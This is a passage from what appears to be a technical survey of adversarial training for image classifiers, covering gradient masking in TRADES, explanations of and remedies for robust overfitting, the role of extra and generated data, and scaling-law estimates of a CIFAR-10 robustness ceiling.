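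| Run | Clean | Ten-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

The unstable run looks better on both metrics that developers normally watch. The common practice of choosing the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy therefore favours the masked model.

How often this happens depends heavily on the settings. Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if PGD accuracy exceeded Square Attack accuracy by at least eight points. On CIFAR-100 at β = 1, all ten runs were unstable at every batch size and learning rate. At β = 3 and the highest learning rate, all ten were unstable with batches of 128 images, seven with 256 and none with 512. At β = 6, at most one run in ten was unstable. Instability was much rarer on CIFAR-10, with one unstable run in six at β = 1 and none at β = 3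 or 6. Most of these runs kept the learning rate constant, which is unusual, but the three runs at β = 1 that lowered it during training were also unstable, averaging 28.80% accuracy under PGD and 4.82% under AutoAttack.

The failure resembles catastrophic overfitting, even though the training attack has ten steps. In some epochs, training accuracy was higher on attacked images than on clean ones. Gradients from the KL term spiked while those from the clean loss stayed steady, which suggests that the failure comes from matching the outputs for clean and attacked images. Li and colleagues think the network overfits to the training attack and reaches a state where gradient methods can't easily separate the two outputs.

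The most direct check for gradient masking is whether Square Attack lowers accuracy more than PGD does. The convergence measure c from Wang, Ma and colleagues takes less compute and can be used during training. Li and colleagues, who call it FOSC, found that it jumped in the epoch when masking began, while PGD accuracy barely changed. They also found that the gradient's signs agreed less from one attack step to the next at the same time.

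Some runs recovered on their own after one unusually large weight update. Li and colleagues imitate this by adding Gaussian noise to the first ten batches of the next epoch whenever FOSC passes a threshold, and they never select a checkpoint whose FOSC is above that threshold. Across the affected seeds, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 12.92% to 19.99%, about the same as in regular runs.

Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, builds FOSC into a screen that runs before attacks that need more compute, and reports that 92% of the configurations the screen flags do mask gradients. That figure doesn't measure how many masked models the screen misses. Talluri also says the literature contradicts itself on whether TRADES is safe. This seems too strong, because the method can be safe at β = 6 on CIFAR-10 and unsafe at β = 1 on CIFAR-100.

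### What remains of the gain over PGD training

In the original comparison, TRADES reached 56.61% accuracy under a 20-step attack, while the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues reached 47.04%. Gradient masking doesn't explain this 9.6-point gap, because the gap is still about nine points under AutoAttack. *MixACM* (2021) lists the PGD network, a WRN-34-10, at 44.04% under that attack. In *MMARD*, Wang and colleagues use a WRN-34-10 teacher that is almost certainly the published TRADES model, since its clean and PGD accuracies match that model's to two decimal places. The teacher scores 53.08%.

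Most of this lead probably comes from the training set-up. With the highest weight decay that Pang and colleagues tried, plain PGD training reached 52.19% under AutoAttack, less than one point behind TRADES. That gap is only a rough estimate of the difference between the losses, because the runs were not a controlled comparison and better weight decay might improve TRADES too. A fair test would also have to match the architecture, early-stopping rule and training data. Data needs particular care because the KL term uses no labels, so TRADES can learn from unlabelled images that plain adversarial training can't use.

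A fair comparison also requires matching clean accuracy. At β = 1, the larger TRADES network had 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% under PGD, ahead of the PGD-trained network by 1.3 and 2.1 points. The loss itself more plausibly explains an advantage of one or two points than one of nine, and at β = 1 even the smaller advantage needs to be checked for gradient masking. The stronger practical reason to use TRADES is that β lets a developer choose how much clean accuracy to give up.

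## Robust overfitting and the need for more data

An adversarially trained network is often most robust some way before the end of training. With further training, it resists more attacks on its training images but fewer on new ones. This decline, known as robust overfitting, has distorted comparisons between methods. It has also led researchers to ask whether the usual datasets are too small for robust training.

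### The gap and the decline

The robust generalization gap is the robust risk on new data minus the average robust loss on the training data. The gap can widen without robust overfitting, for instance if training accuracy rises while test accuracy stays level.

A model that fits the noise in its training labels can't avoid a gap if its output changes slowly enough with the input. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove this for squared error. Let σ² be the error that no model can avoid on new data because the labels themselves vary. Suppose the model's output changes by at most L per unit of change in the input, and the attacker can move the input by ρ. The gap is then at least

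σ² − (√(clean training error) + Lρ)²

With σ² = 0.04, a training error of 0.01 and Lρ = 0.05, the gap is at least 0.0175. But the bound shrinks as the attack grows, so it doesn't explain why adversarial training has a larger gap than ordinary training.

However, Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, prove that very large networks can fit attacked training data almost perfectly and still do well on attacked new data, under conditions on the data quality, the separation of the classes and the maximum perturbation size. They conclude that enough capacity can avoid robust overfitting, although some gap between training and test robustness is inevitable. They prove this by constructing such networks, which doesn't show that training would find them.

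### Best and final checkpoints

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and followed robust accuracy through the whole run. The schedule lowers the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) after 100 and 150 epochs. Robust test accuracy jumped just after the first drop, to 56.8%, and then declined to 48.6% by the end. They found the same pattern on other datasets, including SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers:

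| Dataset | Norm and budget | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Smoother learning-rate schedules didn't help. They only made the curve smoother, and their best checkpoints were worse than with a single sharp drop.

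These curves change the comparison between TRADES and plain PGD training. The published robust accuracy of about 56.6% for TRADES came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of the schedule, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Plain PGD training, stopped at its best checkpoint, reached 57.7% against the same 20-step attack. Rice and colleagues conclude that early stopping alone matches virtually all the gains that newer algorithms had claimed over PGD training by 2020.

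Choosing the best checkpoint on the test set slightly overstates robust accuracy. A smaller network had 53.1% robust test accuracy when its checkpoint was chosen using 1,000 held-out training images, compared with 53.3% at its best checkpoint on the test set.

### Labels that no longer fit

Adversarial training gives each altered image the label of the original. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that this makes some of the labels wrong, because an attack pushes an image towards another class and leaves it more ambiguous. If "cat" is the right label for only 90% of a group of altered cat images, labelling them all "cat" is like mislabelling 10% of the group. In their analysis, this label noise grows with the perturbation budget and with the ambiguity of the clean images.

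To test whether overfitting can come from the labels that attacked images inherit from the originals, researchers attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, then trained a network on the results without further attacks. The network overfitted markedly when the attack budget was 16/255. It didn't overfit on the clean images, or on images with random noise of up to 80/255. In adversarial training, overfitting also depended on the budget and on how confidently an ensemble of models could classify the training images. These experiments show that inherited labels can cause overfitting. They are weaker evidence about standard adversarial training, which uses a budget of 8/255 and ten times as many images.

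The same explanation fits very long training runs. With a constant learning rate, the robust test error of a large network rose and then fell again after 1,000 epochs. Ordinary training shows this pattern too, but often only when many labels are wrong.

Noisy labels also harm robustness more than they harm clean accuracy. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports that error under a PGD attack rose sharply as the share of random training labels increased, while ordinary test error rose much more slowly. A likely reason is that a model that memorizes a wrong label also misclassifies inputs in a small region around that image. Few test images fall inside this region, but an attacker can push many nearby ones into it.

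### An imbalance between attacker and learner

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, attribute robust overfitting to the drop in the learning rate. In their account, the attacker adds faint patterns typical of another class. At a high learning rate the network can't memorize these patterns, so robust accuracy levels off. A lower rate lets it draw finer boundaries around individual images, and it then learns the patterns with the wrong label. For example, it may learn to answer "cat" for a cat image with added dog patterns. Those patterns then count as evidence for "cat", and an attacker can use them to make the network label a real dog "cat".

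Their experiments support several steps of this account:

- Robust overfitting began whenever they lowered the learning rate, and did not appear by the end of training if they left it alone.
- Larger drops caused more overfitting.
- They saved altered training images that had fooled the network at epoch 60. Without a drop, the network later classified fewer than 25% of these correctly. After a drop it got most of them right.
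- If the network had often mistaken cats for dogs on training images before the drop, it tended to mistake dogs for cats more often on test images afterwards. They found this correlation across classes, and it was almost absent without a drop.

Wang and colleagues object that explanations based on memorizing labels can't account for the lack of overfitting in ordinary training. This objection is weak against Dong and colleagues, because ordinary training doesn't alter the images, so their labels still fit. The experiments of Dong and colleagues also count against the imbalance explanation. Their networks overfitted at a constant learning rate, and on a fixed set of images with no attacker to overpower. The drop in the learning rate therefore seems to speed up memorization rather than being its only cause.

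### Loss of features shared between classes

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) examines which features the network uses. Some belong to one class, while others, such as the wheels of cars and trucks, belong to several. Wheels help separate a car from a frog, but they also raise the score for "truck". While the training loss is high, using wheels lowers it overall. Once the loss is low, the extra score for "truck" accounts for much of the remaining loss, so the network can reduce it further by ignoring wheels.

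To measure this, they calculated how much each feature contributes to a class's score under attack, compared these contributions between every pair of classes, and added up the positive similarities. On CIFAR-10, the total rose from 16.7 at epoch 10 to 25.6 at the best checkpoint, then fell to 9.0 by the end of training. Robust accuracy also rose and then fell, from 36.9% to 47.8% to 42.5%.

The measure also fits an odd finding by Wang and colleagues that robust overfitting gets worse as the perturbation budget used in training grows to about 10/255, then gets milder. At 16/255, the network had learned fewer shared features (the similarity total peaked at only 17.5), so it had fewer to lose as it overfit.

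Wei and colleagues also prove, for a simple linear model with three classes, that training drops the shared features entirely above a certain budget, although keeping them would improve robust accuracy. The proof concerns the end result of training, so it doesn't explain why the features disappear late in training. The measurements are correlations, and the similarity total also collapses to 2.1 in catastrophic overfitting, so it may fall whenever robustness does, whatever the cause.

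### Memorized noise that overpowers a good feature

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace robust overfitting to particular training images. They trained 60 robust models for each of four architectures, using six methods and ten random seeds. They call a CIFAR-10 training image robustly unlearnable for an architecture if all 60 models got it wrong at their most robust checkpoints. Of the 50,000 training images, 8,979 were robustly unlearnable for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18, and 1,559 for the largest network, WRN-34-10. Because larger networks can learn many of these images, Lee and Chung argue that the smaller networks fail on them because of limited capacity, not faulty data.

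Their theory uses a two-layer network and two robust features. The network can represent one feature but not the other, and a few training examples contain only the one it can't represent. Training then goes through these steps:

1. The network learns the feature it can represent, and the loss on most examples becomes small.
2. The unlearnable examples still have a high loss, so they dominate the weight updates.
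3. The network can reduce that loss only by memorizing the random noise in those examples.
4. An attacker adds a little of the memorized noise to a new example, and its effect on the output outweighs that of the good feature.

Lee and Chung prove that the robust test error in this model approaches zero without unlearnable examples but is at least about one half with a few of them. The network keeps the good feature in both cases. Lee and Chung therefore disagree with Wei and colleagues, who think the network discards useful features.

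An important limitation of the proof is that during training the attacker may alter only the part of an example that contains the feature, while at test time it may alter the part with the noise as well. The network therefore fails against changes it was not trained on. In contrast, a real PGD attack alters every pixel during training too.

The experiments on real images are more convincing. Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of the learnable images in a CIFAR-10 training set with unlearnable ones, and the more they replaced, the worse robust overfitting became. These results and Dong and colleagues' results on cleaner data make hard or ambiguous training images the best-supported cause. The two explanations may overlap, since some of the 1,559 images that the largest network fails on could have doubtful labels.

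### Why some robust teachers fail

Robust distillation, which trains a student network to match a robust teacher's outputs on attacked images, gives inconsistent results. A teacher from an early checkpoint can prevent robust overfitting in a student of the same design, but a teacher from the end of training makes the overfitting worse. Across publicly available models, Lee and Chung found that more robust teachers tended to produce less robust students.

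Their explanation depends on how confident the teacher is about images that the student can't learn. Suppose an image has two possible classes and the student gives each a probability of 0.5. Training pushes the student's score for the correct class with a strength equal to the target probability minus the student's own. The strength is 0.5 with an ordinary label, whose target is 1, and 0.49 with a teacher that gives the correct class 0.99, so the student memorizes noise just as it would without a teacher. With a teacher that gives 0.5, the strength is zero. The confident teacher may well be right, but it relies on features that the student can't represent.

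Lee and Chung compared two teachers across five distillation methods. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which for ten classes ranges from 0, when the prediction is completely certain, to about 2.3, when every class is equally likely.

| Teacher's entropy on unlearnable images | Clean | AutoAttack | Fall from best checkpoint to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.059 | 84.33% | 40.68% | 7.23 points |
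| 1.882 | 85.10% | 50.59% | 0.53 points |

The choice of teacher mattered far more than the choice of method. But the two teachers also differ in other ways. A teacher that is unsure about hard images may be less confident about all images, so part of the benefit could come from softer labels in general. Across many public teachers, entropy on the unlearnable images correlated strongly with the student's robustness, so it is at least a useful guide for choosing a teacher.

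### Remedies

Early stopping requires no change to the training method, but the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy often isn't the one with the best clean accuracy. Rice and colleagues compared early stopping with standard remedies for overfitting, each at its best setting. These included cutout, which hides a random patch of each image, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels.

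| Remedy on CIFAR-10 | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| ℓ2 penalty on the weights | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| Extra images with machine-made labels | 59.8% | 52.9% |

Adding extra images was the only change that clearly improved on early stopping alone. It still had to be combined with early stopping, because robust accuracy varied widely from epoch to epoch at the end of those runs.

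Adversarial weight perturbation, from *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), perturbs the weights as well as the images. Before each update, it shifts the weights slightly in the direction that most increases the loss on the altered images. It then computes the gradient at the shifted weights and applies the update to the original ones. This favours weights around which the loss is flat. During robust overfitting, the loss around the weights becomes much sharper. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) finds that the gain comes mainly from preventing robust overfitting. Small shifts also improve the best checkpoint a little, but large ones make it worse, probably because the network uses capacity to resist them.

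Weight averaging keeps a running average of the weights over many updates and uses that average as the final model. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, found that data augmentation improves robustness much more when combined with weight averaging. The two plausibly complement each other because averaging works best when the recent checkpoints are all good, and augmentation slows the decline in robustness that would make later checkpoints worse.

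Distillation from a suitable teacher slows the decline in robust accuracy and raises its peak. Wei and colleagues cite a rise from 41% to 48% on CIFAR-10 and find that distillation preserves features that classes share. A soft label that gives "truck" some probability on a picture of a car penalizes the network less for using wheels.

### Why robust accuracy may need more examples

Two years before Rice and colleagues described the late decline, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) drew attention in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* to the gap between training and test robustness. A CIFAR-10 network fitted its attacked training images almost perfectly but had only 47% robust accuracy on test images. Schmidt and colleagues asked whether any method could have done much better with the same data.

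"Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data" uses a simple model with two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1. Each example is a list of d numbers, equal to yθ plus Gaussian noise, where θ is a fixed vector with Euclidean norm √d that the learner doesn't know. The noise in each number has a standard deviation σ proportional to d^(1/4).

With d = 10,000, entries of θ equal to ±1, and σ = 5, each number in an example is only weak evidence of the class, since the signal is 1 and the noise is 5. But a classifier combines 10,000 of them. Even a linear classifier with weights w = yx, built from a single labelled example x, gives new examples a score that averages 10,000 in the right direction, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so its clean accuracy is above 99.9%.

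An ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε reduces the score by ε times the ℓ1 norm of w, as in the linear example earlier. With a single training example, most of w is noise, and the noise makes this norm large. Averaging more examples cancels the noise. For ε = 0.25:

| Training examples | Average clean score | Reduction by the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,170 | about 47% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 7,330 | about 92% |
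| 4 | 10,000 | 5,380 | above 99.9% |

The numbers of examples here are small because d is modest, but they grow with √d. If d were 16 times as large, the learner would need four times as many examples to keep the attack's share of the score the same. Schmidt and colleagues prove that a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough.

Their main theorem shows that no other method can do much better. If the number of examples is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost one half, whatever its model type or computing power. The learner's best estimate of the class centres from the examples is a vector z for one class and −z for the other. With few examples, every entry of z is small. If none exceeds ε, the attacker can subtract z from examples of the first class and add it to those of the second. Both classes then have the same distribution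 from the learner's point of view, so no classifier can tell them apart.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- **The noise level.** Schmidt and colleagues set it so that one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, which makes the contrast as sharp as possible.
- **A budget that stays constant as d grows.** If ε is at most ¼·d^(−1/4), or 0.025 in the example, one example is enough for robust accuracy too.
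- **No prior knowledge.** The learner knows nothing about θ except that its entries come from a Gaussian distribution.
- **Labelled data only.** The theorem counts labelled examples and gives the learner no others.
- **Gaussian data.** If every number is either +1 or −1, a classifier can round each input back to the nearer value, which removes any attack with ε below 1. One example is then enough again, although a linear classifier without rounding still needs many.

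MNIST resembles the case of two-valued data because most of its pixels are nearly black or white. When Schmidt and colleagues added a rounding layer to an MNIST network, the network needed far fewer examples to become robust. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, clean accuracy stopped improving with more data well before robust accuracy did. These experiments suggest that robustness does require more data on natural images, but that the √d rate is specific to the Gaussian model.

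### Images without labels

Much of the extra data that adversarial training needs can be unlabeled. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai et al., 2019) splits robust risk into ordinary classification error and a stability term, which measures how much the predictions change under attack. As in TRADES, only the classification error depends on labels.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues prove in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that unlabelled data closes the gap in the Gaussian model. Their method, self-training, fits an ordinary classifier to the labelled data and uses it to label the rest. In the example above, a classifier fitted to one labelled example is right more than 99.9% of the time, so the learner can use it to label many new examples and average them almost as if the labels were real.

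To enlarge CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of images from the web, and labelled them with a classifier. Adversarial training on the enlarged set beat the best earlier robust accuracy by more than five points. On SVHN, the gain from extra images with machine-made labels was within one point of the gain from real labels. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reached a similar result on CIFAR-10, starting from only 4,000 labelled images. Unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement expected from the same number of labelled ones.

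However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) finds that extra training data can raise a robust model's clean accuracy, lower it, or make it rise, fall and rise again.

### Generated images

In 2021, researchers began to replace the extra web images with artificial ones. They train a generator on the original training set, sample many new images, label them, and mix them into adversarial training. Rebuffi and colleagues used this approach, as did Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a newer diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step, in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. They reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without any outside images. The best model in Bunzel's comparison has since passed that figure.

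It seems odd that generated data helps at all, because a generator trained on 50,000 images has no other source of information about the classes. The theorem of Schmidt and colleagues covers every procedure that turns labelled examples into a classifier, including one that trains a generator along the way, so generated data could not get around the limit in the Gaussian model.

The gain on real images probably has two sources. A generator's design includes assumptions about images, such as that nearby pixels are related, that the learner in the theorem lacks. Generated images also make memorization harder. A classifier trained on the same 50,000 images for 200 epochs can learn the peculiarities of each one, but a steady supply of new images forces it to rely on what they have in common. Consistent with this second explanation, Rice and colleagues saw no severe robust overfitting in their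 runs with 500,000 extra images. Gowal and colleagues gained some robustness from unrealistic images made by Gaussian sampling, which suggests that part of the benefit doesn't depend on realism.

However, producing the extra images and training on them both take compute. Wei and colleagues note that generated data requires far more images and computation than the original set, and suggest choosing images by how their classes relate to one another instead of sampling them blindly.

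## Model size, architecture, scale and the predicted ceiling

A network can use extra training images only if it has the capacity to fit their attacked versions. Lee and Chung's counts of unlearnable images suggest this, since the smallest network had by far the most. The most robust CIFAR-10 models are now very large for such a small dataset, and two groups have tried to predict how much more robust further scaling can make them.

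### Why robustness needs capacity

Mądry and colleagues argued in 2017 that a network needs much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images. A decision boundary that only has to separate clean images can pass close to them, but a robust one has to keep every allowed alteration of each image on the correct side, which may require a more complicated shape.

More recently, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, trained a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights and a WRN-34-10 with 46 million in the same way on CIFAR-10. With PGD training, the larger network had 87.57% clean accuracy and 48.18% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 85.04% and 44.28% for the smaller one. With TRADES and MART, the larger network's AutoAttack accuracy was 2.4 and 2.6 points higher. So four times the weights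 came with roughly two to four more points under AutoAttack, though the two networks also differ in design.

The law of robustness, a theorem by Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke, offers a theoretical reason. As More and colleagues state it, a model that fits n training examples of d numbers each needs far more than n·d weights for its output to change slowly with the input. For CIFAR-10, n·d is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million, and the WRN-34-10 has far fewer weights than that.

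The theorem gives only a necessary condition, so a network with enough weights can still be fragile. It concerns smoothness, and Bubeck and Sellke left open the link from smoothness to robust accuracy on new data, which More and colleagues have only begun to work out. The theorem also assumes that the data are spread out in a particular way. Without that assumption, the known lower bound on the rate of change grows only as n^(1/d). For images of CIFAR-10's size, doubling the number of examples raises that bound by only about 0.02%. Finally, the theorem covers models that fit their training data closely, whereas the strongest recent models see most of their generated images only once or twice.

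Size gives little protection without adversarial training. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) reports PGD attacks on the image input of LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, two open models with billions of weights that answer questions about pictures. The attacks reduced the accuracy of both. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate on clean pictures but lost less accuracy under attack, especially at larger budgets. The models differ in both architecture and training, so the comparison can't show which caused the difference, and a model with lower clean accuracy also has less accuracy to lose.

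Adversarially training a system of that size from the start would take a lot of compute. Bartoldson and colleagues used over 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train their best classifier for CIFAR-10's tiny images. Ordinary training of the original 7-billion-parameter Llama language model took about 4 × 10²² by the usual estimate, only some 30 times as much. A less demanding option is to adversarially train only the image encoder and leave the language model unchanged.

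### Which design choices matter

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 wide residual networks on CIFAR-10. They varied the size, loss, activation function, number of attack steps, length of training, and whether they added a million generated images. They fitted a regression model that predicted the AutoAttack accuracy of held-out configurations from these settings. The most useful predictors were the generated images, the loss and the number of weights. Results depended heavily on the loss and on weight averaging, but adding generated images reduced those differences and made size matter more.

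The activation function was not among the top three. Debenedetti and colleagues compared ReLU with GELU, which earlier work had found to improve robustness. GELU is smooth at zero, which should give the training attack more useful gradients, but it needs about 1.5 times the memory. Bartoldson and colleagues used SiLU, another smooth function, in all their networks, so their results don't show what SiLU contributes.

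Depth and width are the main choices within a wide residual network. The name WRN-70-16 means 70 layers, each 16 times the basic width. Doubling the depth roughly doubles the number of weights, and doubling the width quadruples it. Refining the architecture has brought small gains at the top of the leaderboard. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a modified design from 2023 that raised the record from 70.69% to 71.07%. They gained more by shrinking the network. Their WRN-82-8, with 79 million weights, reached 71.59% with the same training compute as the 267-million-weight WRN-70-16 that set the 70.69% record. The smaller network could train on over three times as many images for that compute, so the gain is better evidence about how to balance size against data than about the best ratio of depth to width.

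Robust models on ImageNet have more varied architectures, including vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate the patches to one another, and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. Some replace the first, patch-cutting layer with a convolutional stem, a few layers of small overlapping filters. In Bunzel's comparison, a ConvNeXt with such a stem comes closest to the clean accuracy of ordinary models. This is weak evidence that stems help, since the comparison doesn't separate the stem's effect from that of the rest of the training recipe.

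### Plug-in modules

Another approach inserts a small module into an existing network. The 2026 module of Gonçalves and colleagues, activation amplification and attenuation (A3), goes near the end of the network, where each channel responds to one learned feature. A small learned layer selects some of the channels. The module adds up the size of the activations in all channels (s₁) and in the selected ones (s₂), and computes

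f = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁)

Attenuation mode multiplies the selected channels by 1 − f and the others by f. Amplification mode multiplies the selected channels by 1 + f and the others by 2 − f. If s₁ = 999 and s₂ = 99, then f = 2/3, so attenuation scales the two groups by 0.33 and 0.67, and amplification scales them by 1.67 and 1.33.

The network uses only attenuation at test time. During training, it also uses the amplified version as an example of what to avoid. One extra loss penalizes the network whenever the attenuated version does worse on an attacked image than the amplified version does on the clean one. Another pulls the attenuated outputs for clean and attacked images together and pushes the amplified output away from them.

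The results for a ResNet-18 with PGD training on CIFAR-10 include two revealing variants:

| Network | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No module | 85.04% | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| A3 | 84.37% | 58.66% | 47.28% |
| Trained with A3, module switched off | 85.11% | 51.56% | 46.72% |
| A3 with an all-or-nothing mask | 83.93% | 52.23% | 46.83% |

A3 gains 9.5 points under PGD but only 3.0 under AutoAttack. Switching the module off in the trained network lowers accuracy by 7.1 points under PGD and about half a point under AutoAttack. At test time, the rescaling therefore seems mostly to make the network harder for PGD to attack, which is a mild form of gradient masking, while most of the gain under AutoAttack comes from the changes to training. In the same tests, two plug-ins from 2021 raised accuracy under PGD but left it lower than the plain network's under AutoAttack.

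A3, a plug-in module, adds about 2% to the weights of a ResNet-18 and almost nothing to the compute. Across three losses and two networks on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.4 to 3.4 points. That is a useful gain for so small a change, but Pang and colleagues had already reached 48.51% on a small network with plain PGD training and no added module, at somewhat lower clean accuracy. A3 may therefore help a well-tuned baseline less than a weak one.

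### The CIFAR-10 record

The ℓ∞ record at 8/255, as AutoAttack measures it, rose quickly and then slowed:

| Year | Model | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | WRN-34-10, PGD training | 44.04% |
| 2023 | WRN-70-16, generated images | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Modified wide residual network | 71.07% |
| 2024 | WRN-94-16, more generated images | 73.71% |
| 2024 | MeanSparse, WRN-94-16 | 75.28% |

In Bunzel's 2026 comparison, no CIFAR-10 model at this budget dates from later than 2024.

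MeanSparse removes small variations of a network's activations around their mean. Its clean accuracy, 93.6%, is almost the same as that of the earlier WRN-94-16, so the extra 1.57 points of robustness seem to involve almost no trade-off. This gain is less certain than the gains from better data, because flattening small variations can also flatten gradients, and an attack designed around that step might reduce the measured robustness.

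### A formula for robust loss

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and training data. They trained wide residual networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generator settings of different quality. They measured quality by FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when the two match. Their main formula, for N weights and D training images, is

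loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + B′ / D^0.23 + E′

with E′ = 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16 and B′ = 9.89 · (1 + FID)^(−0.28).

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. E′ is a floor that neither can lower. Worse images raise the floor and also reduce the part of the loss that more images can remove. To convert loss into accuracy, they fitted a straight line to their trained models:

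robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · loss

The table applies both formulas to the size and data of the 73.71% model, using the best generator's FID of 1.65. The other columns remove the limits one at a time.

| | 73.71% model | Unlimited size and data | Perfect images as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size term | 0.059 | 0 | 0 |
| Data term | 0.075 | 0 | 0 |
| Floor | 0.561 | 0.561 | 0.480 |
| Total loss | 0.695 | 0.561 | 0.480 |
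| Predicted robust accuracy | 73.6% | 83.7% | 89.8% |

The prediction in the first column is good for a model that was not used in the fit. The formula predicts accuracy under a PGD attack, which is usually about one percentage point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack. The last column gives the plateau near 90%.

The formula also shows how to divide compute between model size and data. One training run takes about 7,822·N·D operations, compared with 6·N·D for an ordinary language model, because each adversarial training step has 27 forward passes and each pass uses about 290 operations per weight. A convolutional network applies the same weight at many places in the image. With good generated images, ten times the compute should go into a network and a dataset that are each about three times as large. By this rule, the 70.69% model was too big for its data. A network half the ideal size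 needs only about 10% more compute to reach the same loss, which is often worthwhile because the smaller network runs faster after training.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited perfect images. That is roughly 700 million times the compute used for their best model, and would take 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024 about 3,000 years.

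This estimate is very sensitive to how human level is defined because it lies so close to the plateau. At 10³⁰ operations the formula gives 88.7%, about one point below its limit, and halving that gap takes about 370 times as much compute. Defining human level one point lower would therefore cut the estimate by a factor of several hundred. Bartoldson and colleagues measured human accuracy at 90.46%, slightly above the fitted limit, so taken literally, the formula never reaches it.

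The plateau itself depends on several extrapolations:

- **Perfect images.** No generator in the study had an FID below 1.65. With that generator the limit is 83.7%, and the last six points come from extending a fitted curve to zero.
- **The straight line.** At zero loss it predicts 126% accuracy, so it must bend somewhere. The models behind it had robust accuracies well below 90%, and nothing in the data shows whether it is still straight there.
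- **The form of the curve.** A more complicated formula, which fits even the worst images, has a floor of 0.52. On the same line that is 86.8%.
- **The recipe.** Every model was a wide residual network trained with TRADES at β = 5 against a ten-step attack. Another recipe could have different constants. If the 1.57-point gain from MeanSparse is real, it is worth about four times the compute under this formula.

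The evidence that a limit below 100% exists is stronger than the evidence for where it lies. All three fitting approaches also predict that further gains from scale alone will be slow.

Debenedetti and colleagues reached an even more pessimistic estimate a few months earlier. They took the best model at each level of compute and found that robust accuracy grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.01. At that rate, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by only 1.023, which raises 60% to 61.4%. Going from 60% to 70% would take about five million times the compute.

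That can't be right as a general rule, since models above 70% already existed. One reason it fails is that Debenedetti and colleagues never used more than a million generated images, so extra compute went into bigger networks, more attack steps and more passes over the same data. They noted that scaling looked much better with generated images than without. The exponent is also too small to extrapolate from when it is rounded to two decimals. A reported 0.01 could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015, and at 0.015 the five million becomes about 30,000. A power law has no ceiling, so this one can't be used to confirm or contradict a plateau at 90%.

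Their study also casts doubt on how precisely recipes can be compared. They rebuilt a published set-up with a reported robust accuracy of 63.58% but got 59.92%, despite carefully checking the code and settings. This 3.7-point difference is larger than most of the architectural gains above.

### Attacked images that no longer fit their label

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that some of their best model's remaining errors should not count as errors. They asked three members of their own team and GPT-4 to classify the 2,629 attacked test images that the model got wrong. The three people named the original class about 64% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 44% of the time. The 90.46% figure for human accuracy also includes the 7,371 images that the model got right, on the assumption that people would get all of those right too.

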